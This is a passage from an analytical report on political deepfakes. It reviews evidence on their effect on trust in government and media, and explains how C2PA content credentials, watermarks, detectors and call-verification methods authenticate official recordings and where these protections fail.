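The larger experiments, such as Dan's with an invented scandal, measured effects only on the politician. Petrova reports that the damage to Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma had largely faded within a week, so a single clip seems unlikely to have a lasting effect on trust in the government as a whole.

A fake may also draw on existing distrust. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber asked 601 people to explain their reactions to political deepfakes in their own words. People who distrusted a fake with a plausible message mostly said that the politician was insincere, apparently taking the clip as another example of a politician saying things he did not mean. Such viewers have not lost faith in video, and they may have thought politicians insincere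 before they saw the clip.

The evidence on the press is no stronger. In the British experiment with the fake Obama video, the uncertainty it caused lowered trust in news on social media by a tiny amount. A single false denial by an American politician did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. Weikmann and colleagues, however, found that people considered audio-visual media less credible after learning that a deepfake had fooled them. Such distrust of the medium could lead people either to give up on news or to rely more on outlets that check their footage.

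### Surveys of people who say they have seen fakes

Bohan Zhang and colleagues surveyed about 1,200 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, according to the conference report *Effects of AI Disinformation Content Exposure on Political Cynicism* (Bruns, 2026). People who reported more exposure to AI-generated disinformation thought it was more widespread, and people who thought so were more cynical about politics. More cynical respondents were more likely to support third-party candidates and to refuse to accept the election result.

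These links would exist whether fakes made people cynical or cynical people suspected more fakes. Suppose two people see the same 100 political clips, of which two are fake, and each catches one of the two. The first person mistakes 10 percent of the genuine clips for fakes and would report having seen about 11 fakes. The second, who distrusts politicians, mistakes 30 percent and would report about 30. In a survey, the more distrustful person would therefore report almost three times as many fakes, although both saw the same number.

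Other habits could produce the same pattern. People who spend hours a day reading angry political accounts will see more fakes and more reasons for cynicism unrelated to AI. Self-reports also omit fakes that respondents believed were real.

In *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a UK survey taken weeks before that year's general election, 5.7 percent of respondents recalled seeing specific political deepfakes that had circulated in the country, while about 90 percent were concerned about deepfakes. If each of those 5.7 percent lost as much trust as the Americans who saw the fake bridge, the national average would fall by about 0.014 SD, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. A large national effect would therefore probably have to come from worry about deepfakes, or from many fakes that people do not remember or recognise.

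### Did the trend change after 2022?

AI image and video generators spread widely after 2022. If they had seriously damaged trust in institutions, polls might show a break in the trend around then.

Most of the fall in Americans' trust in government came long before deepfakes. In 1964, 77 percent said they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time, according to *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025). By 1980, after the Vietnam War, Watergate and years of economic trouble, only about a quarter did. Trust rose briefly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and has been at about 30 percent or lower since 2007. It was 19 percent in October 2015, two years before the word "deepfake" came into use, and 17 percent in September 2025.

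Trust in the news media also fell. Between 68 and 72 percent of Americans trusted the mass media a great deal or a fair amount in the 1970s, and 53 percent did in 1997, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* The figure was 32 percent in 2016, according to Gallup's *Media Confidence in U.S. Matches 2016 Record Low*.

The table compares these series with two others. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reports Gallup polling on trust in people who hold or run for public office, and The Daily Beast reports Fox News polling on trust in the federal government.

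| Americans who trust | Pollster | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government in Washington | Pew | 24% | 20% | 16% | 22% | 17% | No figure |
| The federal government | Fox News | No figure | No figure | 31% | 32% | 32% | 25% |
| Officeholders and candidates | Gallup | No figure | No figure | No figure | 46% | 41% | 42% |
| The mass media | Gallup | 36% | 34% | 32% | 31% | 28% | 33% |

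Trust in the media was almost the same in 2026 as in 2022, and trust in government rose and fell without a clear break until 2025. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) reports that average confidence in American institutions has been below 30 percent for five years in a row. The first of those years was 2022, when easy-to-use AI generators were only starting to appear.

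Trust in government did fall in 2026. Besides the Fox News result, Jones (2026), in *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths*, reports record lows in Gallup's measures of trust in the government's handling of domestic and international problems and in all three branches of government. The previous year's figures were 38 percent for domestic problems and 45 percent for international ones, according to Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control*.

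Other explanations for that fall are more likely than AI. In 2026, 89 percent of Americans said government corruption was widespread, ten points more than a year earlier, according to Axios' *89% of Americans say government corruption is widespread* (2026). From 2010 to 2025 the figure had stayed between 72 and 79 percent. Voters had also become more pessimistic about the economy, and in the Fox News poll distrust rose by 15 points even among Republicans, whose party held the presidency.

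Party control explains much of the earlier movement. Bell shows that between May 2024 and September 2025, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, trust in government fell from 35 to 9 percent among Democrats and rose from 11 to 26 percent among Republicans. Deepfakes reached supporters of both parties, so they cannot easily account for changes in opposite directions. It is fairer to compare each party's trust with its own level in Trump's first term. Republicans' 26 percent was close to that level, while Democrats' 9 percent was below their earlier range of 12 to 18 percent.

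Trust in the media also depends on politics. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the recovery in 2026 came from Republicans, whose trust rose from 8 to 22 percent in a year while Democrats' trust slipped from 51 to 50 percent. Overall trust in the media rose even though convincing fakes were easier to make in 2026 than in 2025.

The most relevant poll asked about trust in information as well as in institutions. *State of the Facts 2026* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports this survey of 1,036 American adults, run by a joint research centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The share who had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information on inflation fell from 26 percent in 2024 to 18 percent in 2026, and the share who had that much trust in federal information on elections and politics fell from 22 to 13 percent.

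AP-NORC (2026) found that 37 percent of respondents said it was easy to know whether information is true, little changed since 2024. If the spread of fakes had caused the change in trust, that share should have fallen. Over the same two years, the share with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 to 49 percent among Republicans and fell from 72 to 41 percent among Democrats.

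Outside the United States, the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets found that 37 percent trusted the news, the lowest since the series began, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. Trust fell in 29 of the markets, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru, and held steady or rose in the other 19. People in most of those 19 could use much the same AI tools, so local causes must matter a good deal.

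The polls make a large effect of deepfakes on trust in government unlikely, at least in the United States, but they cannot detect a small one. If deepfakes had lowered trust by 0.1 SD, a poll that would otherwise have shown 17 percent would show about 15 percent. Pew's figure rose by ten points between March 2019 and April 2020, so the polls would not reveal a two-point effect.

### Officials who post AI images themselves

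Governments may also damage trust by publishing synthetic media themselves. In his second term Donald Trump has used official accounts to post AI images of himself as the Pope, a Jedi from *Star Wars* and a muscular man. In September 2025 he posted a threat to send the National Guard to Chicago, with an AI image of himself in front of the city and a line of army helicopters. A year later he posted a picture of New Mexico renamed "New America", which angered many residents.

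Few people would mistake such pictures for photographs, but some official images are realistic. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer arrested after a protest in Minnesota, that had been digitally altered to make her appear to be crying. The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had already posted a version in which she was calm. Kaelan Dorr, a White House communications official, responded to criticism by saying that the "memes will continue".

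Officials have impersonated one another too. In November 2025, the Senate campaign of Republican congressman Mike Collins released a deepfake of his opponent, Democratic senator Jon Ossoff. The fake Ossoff defended his vote on the government shutdown by saying he could never say no to his party's Senate leader.

Other uses of deepfakes are harmless or helpful. AlgoSoc notes that Indian politicians made deepfakes of themselves speaking other languages during the 2024 election, which let them address voters who would not have understood the original.

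Most of the evidence on how such posts affect belief in the same officials' genuine posts is expert opinion. Michael Spikes of Northwestern University said that sharing altered images erodes the trust people should be able to place in the government to give accurate information. Ramesh Srinivasan of the University of California, Los Angeles, feared that AI would worsen an existing lack of trust, but neither he nor Spikes measured an effect.

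An official account that posts realistic altered pictures could plausibly reduce trust in its genuine ones, because viewers who cannot judge a picture by looking at it have to rely on whoever published it. The harm would probably be greatest for pictures that help the government politically, such as those of arrests, because officials have the strongest motive to alter them. But viewers might also learn to treat the account's pictures as jokes and still trust the agency's written announcements, and supporters may enjoy the posts.

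Researchers could test this with a small experiment in which people see one of three versions of a government account. The first would have only genuine photographs, the second would add obviously artificial jokes, and the third would add one realistically altered photograph that reporters had exposed. Participants would then judge genuine photographs and written statements from the same account and from an agency that had posted nothing artificial.

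### A study that could settle the question

To find out whether deepfakes lower trust in institutions, researchers would have to vary people's exposure at random, continue for months and measure each kind of trust separately. The months-long trial of news reports about deepfakes, which would test whether doubt accumulates, could be extended to do this. Participants would receive a regular selection of news, with one of four additions:

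- unrelated stories;
- ordinary reports about deepfakes;
- fakes of officials that have already circulated, each followed by a disclosure that it is fake;
- written false claims about the same officials, also followed by a disclosure.

Comparing the fakes with the written claims would show whether AI video does more harm than any other false story. Using fakes already in circulation and disclosing them promptly would limit the ethical problem of deceiving voters, but the trial could not then measure the effect of fakes that nobody exposes.

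Participants would judge genuine recordings and rate their trust in the officials shown, in named news outlets and in the government, with several questions on each. They would do this before the trial, at intervals during it and several months afterwards. Researchers would need about 6,300 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Measuring trust beforehand could roughly halve that number, because most of the variation between people exists before the trial starts.

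A clear fall in trust would not show that doubt about recordings caused it, since people might think worse of the government simply because they had heard bad things about it. To test for this, researchers could randomly choose half of each group and have a source those people trust confirm when a recording is genuine. If trust in institutions fell less in that half, doubt about recordings would be part of the cause.

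Broadly similar field experiments are feasible. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes one, run during the 2024 American elections, that measured trust in election boards and journalists, among other outcomes. A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, would be cheaper. It could show whether people become cynical before or after they start reporting that they have seen fakes, but not whether something else, such as a scandal, caused both.

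The trial should also run in several countries, including at least one where trust in government is high. Repeating it in Singapore and asking participants whether they believed each fake would show whether people's trust in the government protected it in 2023 or whether the picture of the bridge was unconvincing.

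## How an official can prove that a statement is genuine

The sixth claim in the argument is that authentication can limit the damage from fakes. In the trial proposed above, a source that participants trust tells them which recordings are genuine, but independent experts needed five days to confirm that Netanyahu's café video was. Authentication is quickest when the official publishes proof with the recording. A digital signature can show that a video came from a ministry and that nobody has changed it since. But the proof is often lost before the video reaches viewers, and it does not help someone who receives a private phone call.

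The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body whose participants include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and Sony. The standard's signed data, called Content Credentials, provide a verifiable record of a file's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was changed.

### One minister's video, from camera to viewer

Suppose an environment minister records a two-minute statement that a town's tap water is safe to drink again. The ministry films it with a camera that supports the standard. The first such camcorder was Sony's PXW-Z300 in 2025, according to the Japanese technology writer Kodera (小寺, 2026) in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*. The camera holds a private key, a long secret number, in a protected chip. When the recording ends, the camera's software writes statements about the file, such as the camera model and the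 time. C2PA's technical specification calls these assertions.

The software then runs the video through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, has about 10^77 possible hashes. Changing one bit of the video produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make a second video with the same hash. The software adds the hash to the record as another assertion, which ties the record to this particular file.

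Next, the software lists the assertions in a document called the claim and signs the claim with the private key. The assertions, the claim and the signature together form the manifest, which the camera embeds in the video file. In simplified form, with H for the hash function:

h = H(video)

s = Sign(private key, claim containing h)

A viewer's software computes the hash h′ of the copy it has received, and accepts the copy only if:

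h′ = h and Verify(public key, claim, s) = true

The public key is a number that matches the private key without revealing it. If a forger changes the minister's words, the hash of the altered statement no longer matches the hash in the signed claim. The forger could write a new claim containing the new hash, but could not sign it without the private key.

A public key does not identify its owner, so the manifest also contains a certificate from a certificate authority confirming that the key belongs to a named holder. Websites use the same type of certificate for secure connections. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts. The camera can also get a time stamp from an independent service, which proves that the file and its manifest existed at that moment. Certificates expire, and a manifest without a time stamp eventually becomes invalid (C2PA, 2025).

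An editor at the ministry then cuts the first few seconds, adds subtitles and exports the result. The export produces a new file, so the camera's hash no longer matches. The editing program checks the camera's manifest, then creates a second manifest that contains a new hash, a list of the changes and the camera's manifest as an "ingredient". If the editor inserts a clip from a water company, that clip becomes another ingredient with its own history. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends creating a new manifest only at significant moments such as creation or export, because signing takes computing work and may need online services.

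The ministry still has to attach its own name, because the basic C2PA signature may identify only the camera or the editing program. C2PA's trust list covers authorities that certify hardware and software. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* describes a second signature that a person or organisation uses to confirm its connection to the file. This signature matters more to a ministry than the basic one, since a forger can buy the same camera.

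Finally, the ministry publishes the video, and a viewer uploads a copy to a free verification website. The site shows who signed the file, when, with what tools and whether anyone used AI. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists the possible results:

- "Trusted" means that the credential is intact and the signer is on the trust list.
- "Valid" means that the credential is intact but the signer may not be on the list.
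- "No Content Credentials found" means that the file never had any, or that it lost them.

A "valid" credential is less reassuring than it sounds, because anyone can make their own certificate in the environment ministry's name and sign a fake with it. The credential would be intact, and the only sign of the impostor would be that the certificate is not on the trust list.

### What a valid signature proves

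A trusted signature on the minister's video proves that the holder of a particular key signed it and that the file has not changed since, but not that the water is safe. The minister may be lying or mistaken, or may have filmed the glass of clear water in a different town. Under C2PA's rules, the standard should not judge whether provenance data is good or bad, only whether it is intact and belongs to the file. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that how far viewers can trust the content depends on how far they trust the signer. Microsoft helped to found C2PA, which makes the study's long list of weaknesses more credible.

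Signatures are most useful against impostors. The people who made the fake Zelensky video could copy his face and voice but not his office's private key. Signatures are much less useful when the public distrusts the office itself. A signature from Netanyahu's office on the café video would have shown that the office released it, but most doubters already believed that and suspected the office of faking it. A signature from the camera would have been better evidence because it would have shown that a camera recorded the pictures at a given time.

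A signature also makes its owner answerable for the file. The White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong could have carried a valid White House signature. If the editing tool had recorded the change in the manifest, journalists could have found the edit in seconds. Even without that record, the signature would have kept the White House from blaming the picture on someone else.

### How the proof gets lost

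Credentials most often fail because of ordinary processing rather than an attack. When platforms compress or resize an uploaded video, the hash no longer matches, and many platforms remove the manifest altogether. Messaging apps do the same, so a copy of the minister's video in a family WhatsApp group will normally have no credential.

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online store and give the video a second link to it. That link can be an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the picture or sound that carries an identification number and survives many conversions. It can also be a fingerprint, a number computed from the video's general appearance. Resizing the video barely changes its fingerprint. Fingerprints match similar files as well as identical ones, so C2PA recommends that a person review the match.

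Young and colleagues listed 60 possible outcomes of checking a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint, and found that only 20 justified high confidence, none of them on the basis of a fingerprint alone. In those 20, either the manifest was present and matched the file, or the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file.

Converting the minister's video changes its hash. If a platform has only stripped the manifest, the watermark restores full proof. If the platform has also compressed the video, the watermark leads to the right manifest, but the hashes differ and the software can't tell harmless compression from a changed word. The viewer then has to compare the copy with the ministry's original. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms could add a manifest recording the conversion, which would preserve the chain of proof for viewers who trust the platform.

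#### Filming a screen

A forger can play a fake on a good screen and film it with a camera that signs its recordings. Every statement in the manifest would be true, since the camera really did record those pictures at that time. A label such as YouTube's "Captured with a camera" (PetaPixel, *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future*, 2024) is therefore weak evidence that the filmed scene was real. The forger still lacks the ministry's key, so the trick works only on viewers who check for a camera's signature but not the ministry's.

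#### Stolen keys and faulty devices

In 2025 someone discovered a flaw in Nikon's Z6 III camera that let users combine a false image with a genuine photograph and still get a valid signature. Nikon revoked the camera's certificates, according to the Wikipedia article *Content Credentials*. Revocation can also cast doubt on genuine photographs. If someone steals a signing key, time stamps limit that harm because software can still accept what the owner signed before the theft. They help less with a design flaw, because it may have been there from the start.

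Young and colleagues consider any signature from an ordinary offline device less reliable than one from a well-run online service. The owner of a personal computer can usually replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Phones resist such tampering better. Since version 2.3 of the standard, certificates can record how secure the signing device was, but C2PA has not decided how to explain this to the public. A ministry can avoid much of the problem by signing its videos on a secure server that few employees can use.

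A certificate authority can mistakenly certify an impostor as a ministry. The impostor's statements will then pass verification as the ministry's until the authority revokes the certificate and verification sites update their lists.

#### Making a genuine video look artificial

Attackers can also use credentials to discredit a genuine video. In one of Young and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker takes an authentic picture, uses an AI tool to change an unimportant detail and lets the tool sign the result. The credential correctly records the use of AI, but a website that shortens this record to "AI-modified" makes the whole picture look fake. If somebody altered a plant in the background of the minister's video this way, the label would be accurate but would mislead the public about the speech. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers which part of the picture changed, along with a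 small image of the original.

An attacker could also overload the verification service just before releasing a fake, so that nobody could check it in the first hours. A ministry can reduce this risk by publishing its statement in several places.

#### Old cameras

Most cameras in use cannot sign their recordings. This is a smaller problem for ministries than for witnesses, because an organisation can add a credential to an existing file and vouch for its origin. A minister could record a statement on a ten-year-old camera and the ministry could still sign the file before publication. Viewers would then rely on the ministry's signature, without any evidence from the camera itself.

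Older cameras record the date, time and settings, but in unsigned data that anyone can edit. An attacker could change the date on footage of an old flood and present it as today's. Young and colleagues advise verification sites not to show such data beside signed credentials, because viewers may not notice the difference.

### Marking the fakes instead

EBU (2025), the European Broadcasting Union's report with the vera.ai project, recommends both signing genuine recordings and identifying fakes. Many AI companies put an invisible watermark in whatever their tools produce. If fact-checkers find this watermark in a supposed statement by a minister, they have strong evidence that AI was involved. Full Fact confirmed several British fakes this way.

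A missing watermark is only weak evidence that a recording is genuine. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recordings are fake and that 60 of the fakes carry a watermark. If fact-checkers remove those 60, 40 of the remaining 940 recordings are fake, which lowers the share of fakes from 10 percent to 4.3 percent. But people who want to deceive can choose a tool that adds no watermark, such as an AI model that anyone can download and modify. If only 10 of the 100 fakes carried a watermark, the same check would lower the share only to 9.1 percent.

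Forgers can also remove watermarks. Even beginners can easily erase visible ones, such as a logo in the corner. Invisible ones are harder to remove, but Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed them almost perfectly with little loss of quality. Attackers can also sometimes copy a watermark onto a genuine recording. Google's detector is therefore most reliable when it finds a watermark that nobody had a reason to fake.

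Detection software looks for traces of AI without relying on a mark. Its advantage tends not to last because, as the ACLU of South Dakota explains, a program that can recognise the features of a fake can probably also help forgers remove them. Microsoft's researchers estimate that their detectors might be right about 95 percent of the time on images and videos from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Publicly available image detectors have scored below 70 percent on difficult tests. Fake audio is harder still to detect because voices, languages and recording quality vary so much, and this is a serious weakness because so many fakes of officials are audio.

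Training can make detectors more robust. In one Microsoft experiment, attackers who could only observe a detector's answers fooled it with altered images 41 percent of the time. After the researchers trained the detector on such images, the attackers succeeded 2 percent of the time. But Young and colleagues point out that people trust a detector more as it becomes more accurate, so its remaining mistakes do more damage.

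A detector's result can be used to discredit a genuine recording even when the result is correct. An attacker can use an AI generator to make a similar version of a minister's real video and submit that version to a detector. The detector correctly labels it fake, and the attacker presents the result as if it applied to the original. Young and colleagues conclude that a digital signature on the original is the only trustworthy protection against false claims that a real recording is fake.

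In March 2025 the Philippines announced that it would give election monitors and other accredited institutions a tool to check suspected deepfakes within 30 seconds, according to Manila Bulletin's *Gov't launches anti-deepfake task force, AI tool*. Such a tool is useful for deciding which clips deserve a closer look, but it would be risky for an official to rely on its result alone when denying that a clip is real.

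### Who signs and who displays the signatures

Several camera makers, including Canon, Leica, Nikon and Sony, now support Content Credentials, as does Google's Pixel 10 phone. In June 2025 C2PA began testing products for compliance with its standard. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Companies that have not passed can still use the standard, but other software may not recognise their credentials.

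LinkedIn and YouTube display some credentials, and TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Young and colleagues found that platforms present credentials in very different ways, which makes it hard for people to learn what they mean. The same signed video may have a small symbol on one app, a label hidden in a menu on another and no label on a third.

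The BBC and Canada's CBC/Radio-Canada have begun to attach credentials to some of their material. The BBC research article *Content Credentials* (2025) describes an open-source tool that lets any news organisation sign its material at publication. Broadcasters and the Associated Press are developing the tool with technology companies. Sony and Reuters have demonstrated a system that delivers signed live footage to editors almost immediately.

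A broadcaster needs to make many more changes to keep an unbroken record from the lens to the viewer's screen. Kodera reports that Adobe Premiere can preserve credentials but that the specialist programs newsrooms use to edit reports cannot. Archives, video servers and the equipment that prepares the broadcast signal also need changes. Kodera therefore recommends that organisations measure how many credentials survive their own production process. The minister's video may have no credential when it airs on the evening news, even if the ministry and the broadcaster both support the standard.

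#### Governments

In January 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners in several other countries published guidance on Content Credentials. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) presented it as an introduction to provenance with steps for getting started. The NSA wrote that provenance standards were still new, and that C2PA's was the one gaining ground and on a fast track to international recognition.

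The US Defense Department displays credentials on the website where it publishes its photographs and videos. In Guinea, where deepfakes of the French ambassador circulated in early 2025, the US embassy opened a service that lets people check whether it published a picture. Digimarc, which supplies the technology, says the check works even after the original data has been stripped, because the picture also contains a watermark. Its account gives no figures on how many Guineans use the service.

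The British government began a trial of Content Credentials on 6 October 2026. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* says that the trial covers some of the government's digital content for a few weeks and points people to a free checking tool. It does not say whether the trial includes videos of the prime minister. Official announcements would be the natural place to start, since fakes of Keir Starmer used invented announcements.

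No government appears to sign every video of its leader, though the United States came closest to promising it. In December 2023 Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, said that citizens should be able to know that an image or video is "the authentic material provided by their government" (Fortune, 2023). After the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, the White House said it was exploring ways to verify the president's videos cryptographically, according to TechSpot's *White House seeks to cryptographically verify Biden videos to mitigate deepfake risks*. The White House gave few details, SC Media noted, and does not seem to have carried out the plan.

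The national archives of Britain, Estonia, Norway, Australia and the United States took part in a project that stored digital fingerprints of public records in a shared, tamper-evident database. The records included videos from the UK Supreme Court, according to the University of Surrey's *How to know where things come from*. Because the archives shared the database, no single archive could replace a record unnoticed, a safeguard that a signature from one ministry doesn't offer.

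If a ministry signs only some of its videos, viewers can confirm that a signed video is official but learn almost nothing from a missing signature, as the calculation about unsigned recordings showed. If an office signed every video of its leader and said so publicly, viewers who found an unsigned copy would have a reason to look for the original.

### What the law requires

Most laws in this area require AI companies to mark artificial media, and few help an official prove that a recording is genuine. The table lists the main duties and when they take effect.

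| Place | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative AI must mark output so that software can detect it as artificial | August 2026 |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers must add hidden marks, offer a visible label and supply a free detection tool | August 2026 |
| California, same act | Large platforms must keep and display provenance data | January 2027 |
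| California, same act | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders must let users add provenance data | January 2028 |
| China | Providers must mark AI content and label it clearly where it could mislead the public | January 2023, with more detailed labelling rules from September 2025 |
| India | Providers and platforms must label realistic AI content, and large platforms must ask uploaders to declare it | February 2026 |
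| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Providers must tell users when realistic media comes from AI | January 2026 |

In the EU, a company that breaks the marking rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A code of practice sets out how companies can comply. The rule covers text as well as pictures and sound, and by August 2026 Anthropic had begun watermarking the text its models write, according to *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026). China also forbids people to delete or hide the labels. India's draft rules would have required a label covering a tenth of the picture, but the final rules dropped that requirement.

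These laws will probably catch careless and commercial fakes more often than hostile ones, because a Russian intelligence service or a gang of fraudsters has no reason to obey them. California's law also requires marks to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible, but Young and colleagues doubt that any current technique achieves this.

Two provisions in the California law could help people verify genuine recordings. Platforms will have to keep credentials where technically possible, and new cameras will have to offer signing. Young and colleagues warn that the platform rule could lead platforms to display unsigned data, which anyone can falsify, beside secure credentials. They also mention recent American bills that would require state agencies to add provenance data to everything they publish. That rule would help officials most, because it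 would give the public a reason to expect a signature.

### Proving who is on the phone

A diplomat who gets a phone call from a supposed foreign minister has no file or manifest to inspect and has to decide within minutes whether the caller is genuine. The best checks use something that the impostor does not control.

The simplest method is for the recipient to hang up and call back. An impostor can choose the name and number that appear on the screen, but usually can't answer the ministry's switchboard. The recipient must find the number independently, as the FBI advised in May 2025, because an impostor may supply a false one. The man in Singapore who lost S$4.9 million could have called the cabinet office on its published number before sending any money.

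A request that arrives on Signal is best checked by office telephone or in person, because calling back through the same app is less safe. The impostors in the FBI's warnings often ask for login codes, which let them take over a real account. A message sent to that account to check the request would reach the impostor, who would confirm it.

An agreed code word works even when no other channel is available. The FBI recommends one for families, and a minister's private office could use the same method. Both sides have to agree on the word in advance, preferably face to face, keep it out of messages and replace it after anyone says it on a suspicious call. It works badly when the two sides have not been in contact before, which is how many impersonations of officials begin.

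People without a code word can ask about something only the real person would know. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received calls from someone using a convincing copy of chief executive Benedetto Vigna's voice. When the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up. The question has to be about something private, since an impostor can look up anything that has appeared in the press.

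With a verified channel, the recipient checks the account rather than the content of the conversation. Signal lets two users compare a safety number, which changes if someone registers the account on a new phone. The name on a Signal account doesn't prove who is using it, because users choose it themselves, as the impostor did with "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". A foreign ministry could exchange lists of official accounts with its counterparts through their embassies and instruct its staff to ignore requests from any other account.

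American phone companies also sign calls, with a grade that shows how well they know the caller. Lingo Telecom gave the fake Biden calls the highest grade, although the caller had no right to use Kathy Sullivan's number. The signatures were technically sound, but Lingo had not done its checks. Content Credentials would have the same weakness if a certificate authority were careless.

Official accounts offer similar protection for public statements. Tal Hagin told Chowdhury that proving a video on an official government account is AI-generated requires much stronger evidence than proving it of a random TikTok video. A viewer who receives a startling clip of a minister can therefore look for it on the ministry's website. This needs no new technology, but hackers can take over an official account, as they did with the Ukraine 24 news ticker.

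### What signing does to people who cannot sign

The most serious objection to provenance systems is that they help those who already have power. A ministry has a certificate, new cameras and staff who know how to use them, while a villager who films soldiers shooting a neighbour has an old phone and sends the clip through WhatsApp. If the public learns to trust signed recordings, people may believe the ministry's signed denial over the villager's unsigned clip.

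C2PA adds to this risk by advising readers to treat content with missing or invalid credentials cautiously, although it also says that ordinary handling can remove them. Young and colleagues expect most files to fail provenance checks until the standard becomes much more common. They want companies to plan for genuine recordings that lack provenance data, such as footage of human rights abuses.

A minister whose office signs every video could deliberately dismiss a genuine leaked recording of a bribe because it lacks the office's signature. The argument is unsound, since a leaker wouldn't be expected to have the ministry's signing key, but it sounds technical and could persuade people. Signing would then make it easier for officials to pass off real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

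Witnesses who can sign their recordings instead risk being identified. Masnick describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to give reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her editing software, which supports C2PA because her distributors require it, asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. WITNESS fears that such details could be attached to the footage and reveal who she is. The World Privacy Forum adds that credentials can include the exact location of a recording. In an authoritarian country, that could be enough for the police to find a witness.

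The standard offers some protection. C2PA describes the system as opt-in, strongly encourages software makers to let users control what the manifest includes, and allows people to remove assertions later, provided the manifest records that something was removed. But these protections depend on the software maker's choices and on users understanding what their software records. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules for AI, and its director, Sam Gregory, names C2PA's work as part of the answer to false claims that genuine material is fake, along with detectors that work on compressed footage. WITNESS therefore objects to careless design of provenance systems.

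The objection is strong against making signatures a general test of truth, but much weaker against asking governments to sign what they publish. A ministry publishes under its own name, has no need to hide where it held a press conference, and can afford the equipment. To avoid casting suspicion on people who don't sign their files, verification sites could warn about a missing signature only when the supposed publisher is known to sign everything. For other unsigned files, they could state that they have no information about the origin.

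## Whether labels, credentials and training restore belief in genuine recordings

A minister gains little from signing every video unless viewers notice the signature, understand it and believe the video more because of it. Signatures, labels on AI-made material, content warnings and training should all be judged by how much they change belief in fakes and how much they change belief in genuine material. Researchers report the effect on fakes more often, and few have used recordings of officials. So far, these remedies have been better at making people doubt misleading material than at making them believe genuine material.

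### Credentials in a social media feed

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) ran the most detailed test of credentials in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. Their team included employees of Adobe and the BBC, which both take part in C2PA. They showed 595 Americans and Britons an imitation Twitter feed with nine posts, seven with pictures and two with videos. Participants rated the posts first without credentials and then with an icon on each post that opened a panel listing who had signed the file and how they had changed it.

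About half the participants saw an intact record on every post. The others saw some posts with an incomplete record, meaning someone had edited the file in software that doesn't support the standard, and some with an invalid record, meaning someone had tampered with it. The researchers did not explain these terms, because platforms often introduce new labels without explanation.

The table shows how trust in the picture or video, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed after the credentials appeared. A post counts as honest if its picture or video really showed what the accompanying claim stated.

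| Record shown | Honest posts | Misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, in a feed where every record was intact | +0.05, not distinguishable from zero | −0.24 |
| Intact, in a feed where some records were faulty | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

Intact credentials lowered trust in misleading posts, especially those with pictures combined from several sources, because the panel showed the original images. They had much less effect on trust in honest posts. A faulty record lowered trust in an honest post far more than an intact record raised it, and an invalid record lowered trust in honest posts more than in misleading ones.

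The figures are uncertain because the feed contained so few posts, and the one for honest posts with an incomplete record rests on a single news article. But Feng and colleagues also compared people who saw that article with an incomplete record to people who saw it with an intact one. The change in trust was 0.48 points less favourable in the group that saw the incomplete record, so the incomplete record probably caused most of the loss.

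Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of a picture's provenance record with that of the picture itself. If an honest photographer crops a picture in old software, the record becomes incomplete, and viewers trust the picture less than if it had no record. The same could happen to a ministry's genuine video if a broadcaster's editing program breaks the chain of signatures. The researchers tried four names for the feature and three icon designs, and none made a clear difference. They did not test whether plainly explaining the fault would help.

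The experiment also can't show how many people would look at credentials in daily life, because the survey scrolled to each post and highlighted it, and participants had already learned where to click. The information is harder to find on real platforms. When Young and colleagues shared an AI-made image with Content Credentials on several platforms in February 2026, LinkedIn displayed the credentials icon automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the uploader declared the use of AI, and viewers had to select it to learn more.

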